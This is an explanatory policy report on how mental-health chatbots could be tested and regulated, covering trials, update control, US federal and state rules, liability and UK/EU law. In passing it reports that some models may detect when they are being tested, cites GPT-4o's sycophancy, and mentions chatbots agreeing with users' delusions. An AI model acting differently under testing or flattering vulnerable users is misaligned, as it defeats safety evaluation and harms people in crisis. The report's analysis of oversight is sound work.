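Dorsey wanted "years of safety data across thousands of individuals" for a chatbot sold without a prescription. Even if none of 3,000 users came to harm, the true rate could still be higher than most people would accept if the harm were suicide.

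Some depressed people attempt suicide whatever treatment they get, so researchers would need to compare the rates of attempts with and without the chatbot. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people would attempt suicide during the study without the chatbot, and that the chatbot doubled the risk. A trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No start-up could run such a trial before selling its product, so evidence on rare harms has to come mainly from tracking users after it goes on sale.

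Simulated conversations can provide some of the missing evidence. If a chatbot recognised all 300 crises in a set of independent tests, the same rule would put its miss rate below about 1% for crises of that kind. A company could run this test in an afternoon without endangering anyone. But testing 300 versions of one blunt message would provide much weaker evidence than testing 300 different ways real people hint at suicide. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist on the committee, also warned that some models can detect when they are being tested, so their replies may not show how they treat real users.

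### When the product changes

A pill's formula is fixed, so a trial of fluoxetine (the antidepressant sold as Prozac) still applies to the fluoxetine that patients take years later. Dorsey told the committee that he worried about a chatbot changing after a 12-week study, perhaps to keep people using it longer or to show them more advertisements. Liran's example was an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI reversed it. A therapy company that always used the latest version would have exposed its patients to the fault.

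Torous pointed out that many mental health chatbots combine two products, a large company's model and a layer that a small company has built on top of it. Either company can change its part, and the small company may not control when its supplier updates or retires the model it tested.

Critics of lengthy trials argue that the results will be out of date by the time researchers publish them. According to an article on Mondaq, the FDA acknowledged at the November meeting that its usual methods suit static devices better than rapidly changing AI. Diana Zuckerman instead warned that the speed of change makes these systems nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency short of staff.

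A company could partly avoid the problem by selling only the tested version until it had evidence for the next one. Trials need not take years, since participants in the Therabot study used the chatbot for four weeks. The drawback is that the company couldn't fix the tested version's faults in the meantime, and users should not have to wait for a depression trial to get safer replies about suicide.

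Congress authorised a compromise in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. When a company applies to sell a device, it can describe the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application, as long as they pass the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

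For a therapy chatbot, a plan might let the company correct a crisis message if the new version passes every safety test that the old one passed. Replacing the language model is a bigger change, because test conversations can't show that the new model relieves depression as well as the old one. The plan could require the company to randomly assign new users to the old or new version and compare their symptoms. In the invented example, the tested chatbot was 2 points better than a sham. To show that a new version kept at least half of that benefit, the company would need about 566 people per group, which a popular app could recruit quickly.

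Companies also need to test for drift, a gradual change in how well a product performs. Drift can happen without a planned update, for instance if users start describing self-harm in new slang. A basic test sends the chatbot the same conversations at regular intervals and compares the replies, but the company must also add recent examples to check whether the chatbot responds well to new slang.

The speakers disagreed about who should do this testing and when. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team thought that developers should test continuously and that the FDA should audit how they do it. Leo Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT wanted the agency to make companies let outside researchers run their own tests with simulated users. Abrams wanted evidence about drift before the FDA authorised a product, because he thought the agency too often approved devices first and dealt with problems later. A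 company could provide some of that evidence by running the same tests on successive versions before it applied.

UpDoc, a small digital health company, reduced the problem through its design. The FDA cleared its diabetes app in December 2025, and the company announced this the following June. Patients talk to the app by voice or text about adjusting their insulin under a plan their doctor has set. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and a large language model handles only the conversation. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators, according to the law firm Steptoe.

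The same inputs always produce the same dose, so a reviewer can check the calculation much as they would check a calculator. The language model could still get a spoken blood sugar reading wrong or explain the dose badly, but the company can test for those errors because it knows the right answer.

A therapy chatbot can copy this design only in part. Fixed rules could determine the next exercise and when to bring in a person, while the language model worded the replies. But in therapy, the wording is part of the treatment. A model that didn't choose the exercise could still write replies that agree with a user's delusion. Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make slightly more of the decision with each new product, and the evidence they need should increase accordingly.

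### Matching proof to the claim, the user and the supervision

No single standard would suit all these products. If every chatbot needed two large trials, simple products for stressed adults might disappear. If a waitlist trial were enough for all of them, a seriously depressed person could end up relying on a product that worked no better than a sham. A workable set of requirements might look like this:

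| Claim and setting | Proof of benefit | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| "A place to talk through a hard day", for adults | None, if the company claims no improvement | Tests with simulated crises and delusions, repeated after every update |
| "Reduces stress", for adults | One randomised trial against an ordinary app or general-purpose chatbot | The same tests, plus a record of harms during the trial |
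| Treats depression alongside a clinician's care | One trial against a sham that meets its primary endpoint and also measures daily functioning | The above, plus regular reports to the clinician |
| Treats depression in people with no other therapy, on prescription | Two independent trials, one against a sham and one against usual care | The above, plus a measured rate of missed crises and follow-up after treatment ends |
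| Treats mild depression without a prescription | The above, plus an independent trial without clinical supervision | The above, plus tracking of tens of thousands of users |
| Diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician | The above, plus a study comparing its diagnoses with clinicians' | The above, plus proof that it stops and refers users when the diagnosis is uncertain |

At any of these levels, a company that wanted to serve people under 22 would need separate evidence for each age group, because a result in 40-year-olds may not apply to a 15-year-old.

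The second row is stricter than current practice for many wellness chatbots, but it follows from the FTC's existing standard. It includes general-purpose chatbots as a comparison because ChatGPT did about as well as the therapy app in the ChatMind trial.

Companies could try to avoid the higher levels by claiming less, as supplement makers do. Some users will be suicidal whatever a company says about its product, so the safety tests should depend on what the product does and who uses it, even when the company makes no health claim.

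The other difficulty is cost, because many funded start-ups can afford a trial with 284 participants but not the tracking of 30,000 users before a product goes on sale. Germany already allows paid use of promising health apps for a limited period while their makers finish a study. A regulator could similarly let a chatbot move up one level at a time, starting with supervised patients and using their results to decide whether to allow it for people with no clinician.

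## Who should oversee these chatbots, and at what point?

Regulators can act before a chatbot goes on sale, when its maker advertises it, when the chatbot claims a professional title or does a professional's work, while someone is talking to it, or after someone gets hurt. None of these controls covers every product people use for support. By December 2026 the states had written most of the new rules, while Congress was still considering bills.

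| Point of control | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale: FDA review | Treatments that do not work or fail safety tests | Wellness and general-purpose chatbots, and harms too rare for a trial | Expensive trials and delay | No mental health chatbot authorised, and no guidance on generative AI |
| At the claim: FTC and state attorneys general | Promises without good evidence | Chatbots whose makers promise nothing about health | Low for honest sellers, but customers have often paid already | FTC inquiry unfinished, and several states suing |
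| At the title or activity: licensing boards | False credentials and, in a few states, unlicensed therapy | Chatbots that support people without calling it therapy | Loss of useful products where the law bans the activity | Pennsylvania's medical board suing Character.AI |
| During the conversation: companion-chatbot laws | Operators with no plan for a crisis, and users who think the chatbot is human | Poor advice outside a crisis | False alarms, interruptions and age checks | Laws in force in New York and California, with other states following |
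| After harm: product liability | Serious injuries with a clear record | Harm from missed care, and injuries nobody traces | Years of litigation after the damage is done | Dozens of suits against OpenAI, and settlements by Character.AI |

### Before sale

Premarket review is the only one of these controls that makes a company show its product works before anyone uses it, but so far it has had no effect on the chatbots people use. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from Congress's audit office, confirms that the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that allows faster review, which customers could easily mistake for authorisation.

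In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks questions but sets no policy. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. For earlier kinds of AI, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued its main guidance years later. Meanwhile, it made policy case by case, accepting its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

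In the paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if the company monitored it closely afterwards. It also suggests that developers of large language models could voluntarily file information about them, which a small therapy company could cite in its own application. The small company would still have to test the finished chatbot. According to Covington, the paper does not help developers determine whether their chatbots count as devices.

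Diana Zuckerman and Public Citizen's Michael Abrams want strict review of anything that offers therapy. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Zuckerman argued that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a product's warnings. She also opposed selling devices for major depression without a prescription. Abrams wanted Congress to fund the agency's work to reduce industry's influence over it.

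Abrams also feared, with some legal basis, that a company could use FDA authorisation as a defence when an injured customer sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strictest route, blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or labelling was unsafe. Devices with 510(k) clearance generally get no such protection. Abrams wants AI therapy devices to start in class III, where premarket approval is the usual route. His proposal would therefore give patients better evidence but could make it harder for them to sue. Congress would have to change the statute to prevent that.

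Slingshot AI's Thomas Hull, by contrast, urged the committee not to recommend detailed new rules for wellness products like Ash. That approach would keep Ash available to adults who find it useful, but Slingshot would continue to judge for itself whether Ash is low risk.

### At the claim or the title

The FTC can act against the maker of a wellness chatbot even if the FDA leaves the product alone, because the FTC's power depends on what a company tells customers. It has already used that power against sellers of AI. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion article, describes the agency's action against DoNotPay for promoting a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional. The agency also ordered Workado to stop making unsubstantiated claims about its AI-detection software. It could easily act against a company that sold a "robot therapist" in the same way.

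In a 2025 inquiry, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their chatbots, including how they enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years to produce a public report, and the FTC has apparently published no findings so far.

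A second investigation may move faster. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the subpoenas in October 2026. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* reported that an agency spokesperson had confirmed an investigation of several AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The investigation appears to be separate from the 2025 orders, and it is unclear how much it concerns mental health.

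In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy that could complicate replies to people in crisis. It would treat AI developers as likely to have deceived customers if they steer a model's answers towards goals users do not expect. A Techdirt article argues that this would violate the First Amendment. Read literally, the policy might apply to a chatbot that withholds accurate information about methods of suicide. Most users would probably expect a chatbot to withhold it, and a company could protect itself with a clear notice, but the final policy should say so.

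Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* calls the suit the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider. Kentucky alleges, among other things, that some of the company's chatbots give minors mental health advice without a professional degree. Florida and eight other states have since sued OpenAI, mainly over what it told the public about safety.

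Licensing boards and state laws on AI therapy can stop a chatbot from inventing credentials and, in a few states, from offering therapy at all. They do much less to regulate a general-purpose chatbot that only listens to an unhappy teenager.

### During the conversation

Companion-chatbot laws set duties that apply once a person starts talking to the chatbot, whatever its maker advertised. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. New York also requires operators to remind users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human.

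California requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human only if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators must also publish their crisis plans, and those that know a user is a minor must do more, including reminding the user every three hours to take a break. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while Californians who suffer an injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that users there can therefore go to court without waiting for a regulator.

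Whether these laws cover ChatGPT depends on their definitions. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which describes ChatGPT fairly well. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, but exempts those that companies primarily design and market for research, technical help or efficiency. OpenAI would therefore have a better argument that New York's law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

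The CHAT Act, a bill in Congress, is narrower still. It defines a companion chatbot as one whose "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). Few people would say this is ChatGPT's primary purpose, so a law meant to protect children from chatbots could fail to cover ChatGPT, which is at the centre of most of the lawsuits.

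There is little evidence that the required reminders work, and someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year already knows it is a program. At the FDA's meeting, Thomas Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, and that regulators may need to limit what the software can do.

The crisis duty is more useful, but a company can meet it with a weak plan. Clinicians interviewed by Cooper and colleagues said a chatbot must assess suicide risk properly and guarantee a referral to care. One recommended that it react to three to five extreme messages in a row, even if the user spread them over a day. The New York and California laws do not set a maximum rate of missed crises, so an operator could have a sensible plan and software that often fails to carry it out. GAO reports that experts doubt whether some existing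 guardrails work.

Other states have followed quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* counts more than 140 state bills on AI in mental health, a separate but overlapping category. Most bills fail, so enacted laws are a better guide to what companies must do. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found that states had enacted 16 of about 100 chatbot bills.

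### Congress and the White House

Bills in Congress would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human or licensed professionals, and to link to crisis services. Some would also require age checks, bar minors from AI companions, encourage users to take breaks or limit the use of their data. Stanford HAI describes the federal proposals as narrowly focused on minors, so they would do little for a depressed adult. In April 2026, the American Medical Association asked Congress to act on chatbots that give mental health advice (Bossetta, 2026, *AMA Says Congress Must Act To Ensure Safety Of AI Chatbots*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

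In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at reducing the states' role. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. He also called for federal legislation to override such laws, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the New York and California laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

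In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for that legislation. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) explains that it would override many state AI laws but let states enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. It is uncertain how much of California's SB 243 would survive, because the law protects adults as well as children and was written specifically for chatbots. The framework does support requiring services to reduce the risk of self-harm if minors are likely to use them.

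### After harm

People can sue over any product, including one no regulator has examined, and the fear of being sued may make companies more careful. Palmer and Schwan doubt this is enough. Most apps are cheap, so a dissatisfied user is more likely to delete one than to hire a lawyer. If a treatment helps 70% of people, someone in the other 30% can't easily show it was defective. A company may also treat penalties as a cost of doing business, as Palmer and Schwan think many supplement sellers do.

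Those objections apply more to useless products than to dangerous ones, since families who have lost a child do sue. A more general problem is deciding who should pay. Nicholas Jacobson told the FDA's committee that developers should be mainly responsible when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that the organisations that deploy AI are usually liable now, because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice system that covers doctors. A clinic could therefore be sued over a fault in a language model it could not inspect.

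### Proposals to fill the gaps

Jacobson wants regulators to support purpose-built chatbots with expert-reviewed training data, several layers of safety checks, a way to reach human help and structured monitoring after release. He warned the FDA against authorising products only for one diagnosis at a time, since many patients have several disorders, or only on prescription, since many people already use general-purpose chatbots without these protections. He would judge chatbots against human performance, as people do with self-driving cars, rather than expect perfection.

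This approach would get useful products to people sooner, but someone has to do the monitoring. In the Therabot trial, Jacobson's staff reviewed every message, which would be too expensive for an app with a million users.

Leo Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT propose sharing oversight with outsiders. Companies would have to provide an interface for independent researchers, clinicians and patients to test the chatbot and help design the safety standards. The testers would simulate crises with invented people, so nobody would need to read users' real conversations. Congress or a state could require the same access to ChatGPT without first deciding whether it is a medical device. Testers would have to keep changing their scenarios, or companies would train their models to pass familiar ones.

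Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked for a public register of cleared digital mental health tools, to help patients and clinicians distinguish them from products that the FDA has not reviewed. A register would cost little and restrict nobody, but at present it would list apps such as Rejoyn and SleepioRx and no chatbots. Palmer and Schwan propose voluntary certification for non-prescription products, with independent audits, which could give people more to choose from. The American Medical Association tried something similar in 1905, when it set up a council to evaluate drugs and publish a list of acceptable ones, but Americans' spending on patent medicines kept rising.

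Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested modeling oversight on how clinicians earn their credentials. Examiners would assess the development team, review transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep checking the product after release. The FDA is considering a related "competency assessment" based loosely on how physicians are trained, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The assessment would combine laboratory tests with confirmation in clinical use.

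Credentialing suits chatbots because they converse, so an examiner can see how they handle a difficult patient. Unlike a newly licensed therapist, though, a chatbot can behave very differently overnight after an update. An exam can also test only whether a chatbot follows good practice, not whether its users recover, so a company that claims its chatbot treats depression would still need a trial.

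Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care and compared chatbots with familiar products and services. An over-the-counter drug has to relieve a specific condition, while a supplement comes with only a general promise. Primary care providers must treat a patient effectively or refer them to someone who can. A yoga teacher can make the exercises more or less helpful but does not guarantee that a student's health will improve.

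For supplement-like chatbots, the experts worried less about whether the product worked than about whether people would use it in place of treatment or friends. They disagreed about whether a weak but mostly harmless chatbot was a responsible product, and about whether benefits for many users could justify severe harm to a few. A psychiatric nurse cited lamotrigine, a bipolar disorder drug with about a one in 1,000 risk of a serious skin reaction that can be fatal. Most of the experts from medicine and health policy would accept a similar risk for a chatbot with comparable benefits, while those from ethics and design had strong reservations.

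The comparison with lamotrigine is weak for today's chatbots because the drug has proven benefits, and a prescriber warns the patient about the rash and can stop the treatment. The four categories also depend on what a company chooses to guarantee, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to guarantee no more than a yoga teacher does. Another difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the same chatbot can go from small talk to talking about self-harm within one conversation.

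### Britain and the European Union

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, considers both what a mental health product is for and how much it does. Under its 2025 guidance, software that tailors treatment to a patient is more likely to be a medical device than software that only displays information. But makers can certify many low-risk software devices themselves, so device status does not always mean independent review. Medtech Insight's *Therapy Chatbots And Medtech Laws* noted that new rules on monitoring devices after sale would take effect in June 2025. The Online Safety Act covers general-purpose chatbots that search the web or let users share characters, but it leaves out some private, one-to-one chatbots. In February 2026 ministers said they would close that gap.

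EU device law also relies on the maker's stated purpose and excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Before software that guides treatment can be sold, an independent body usually has to check it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious. The Act bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Data protection authorities can also act. Mills reports that Italy fined Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly over its age checks. The EU therefore has more ways than the United States to act against a manipulative companion chatbot, but none of these rules requires the maker of a wellness chatbot to prove that it helps.

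### Two cases

Suppose an app for adults advertises that ten minutes of chat a day will lift your mood. The FDA would probably leave it alone if the maker mentioned no disorder. A licensing board would have little reason to object, although Illinois might treat improving someone's mood as therapy. The app could follow every crisis rule in California even if it didn't work, and few customers would sue because their mood hadn't improved.

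The FTC is best placed to act because it can demand the evidence behind the claim. One good trial comparing the app with an ordinary one would answer most of the question. But there are thousands of apps, and the FTC has to notice this one first. Congress could require app makers to file their evidence with the FTC, where researchers and competitors could look for weak studies. This would go a step beyond the notices that supplement makers send the FDA, and it would cost an honest company little beyond the trial it should already have run. Full FDA review would be excessive for such a modest claim.

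Suppose a 15-year-old who uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework tells it late one night that she wants to die. The maker has advertised no mental health benefit and the chatbot has claimed no licence, so the first three controls offer her almost no protection. A lawsuit would come too late, so of the five controls, only duties that apply during the conversation could help her that night.

If a student hints at suicide to a homework chatbot in California, the company would probably have to refer her to a crisis service. In New York, it might argue that the law does not cover a homework tool. In either state, the software would first have to recognise what she meant, and she might ignore the phone number and keep typing. Outside testing would be valuable because it could show how often the chatbot misses a hint of suicide or gives in after an hour of conversation. A register of cleared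 tools would not help her, since she was not looking for a therapist.

Some bills in Congress would ban minors from using AI companions. If such a ban covered general-purpose chatbots, it could prevent a dangerous conversation, but it could also cut the girl off from the only place she has mentioned the problem. Nearly two-thirds of the young people in the RAND survey who sought advice from a chatbot had told no one. Age checks would also affect adults. More than a third of people who asked AI for health advice told KFF that privacy was a major reason, and some might stop asking if they had to show identification.

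### What restriction costs people with no other help

Palmer and Schwan describe a "funneling problem" in the FDA's current rules. Because the regulated apps require a prescription, people who can't find a clinician can't get a tested app either, and may turn to an untested one. Slingshot made a related complaint when it blocked Ash in Illinois. According to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), the company told users that the law had banned such apps "while leaving unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm". The company has an interest in saying so, but people in Illinois could still use ChatGPT.

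A ban on a chatbot has less effect when users switch to a similar one. Suppose 100,000 people with no other help use a chatbot that relieves depression in 5% of them and seriously harms one in 10,000. A state bans it, and 70,000 of them switch to a general-purpose chatbot with the same benefit and risk. The ban changes outcomes only for the other 30,000. It prevents about three serious harms and denies about 1,500 people relief from depression.

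Nobody knows the real figures, and with different ones the ban could be the better choice. If the chatbot worked no better than whatever people did instead, such as walking or calling a friend, banning it would not reduce the number of recoveries. If it also kept some people from seeking treatment, the ban would help them.

That uncertainty favours rules that make chatbots safer without taking them away. Requiring companies to handle users' crises safely, and checking this with independent tests, would protect people who use ChatGPT as well as those who use Ash, and adults with no therapist could keep using both. The tests would be a greater expense for a small company than for OpenAI, so a regulator could provide a shared set at little or no charge. A company that offers its chatbot as someone's only treatment for serious depression should still have to run trials before selling it.
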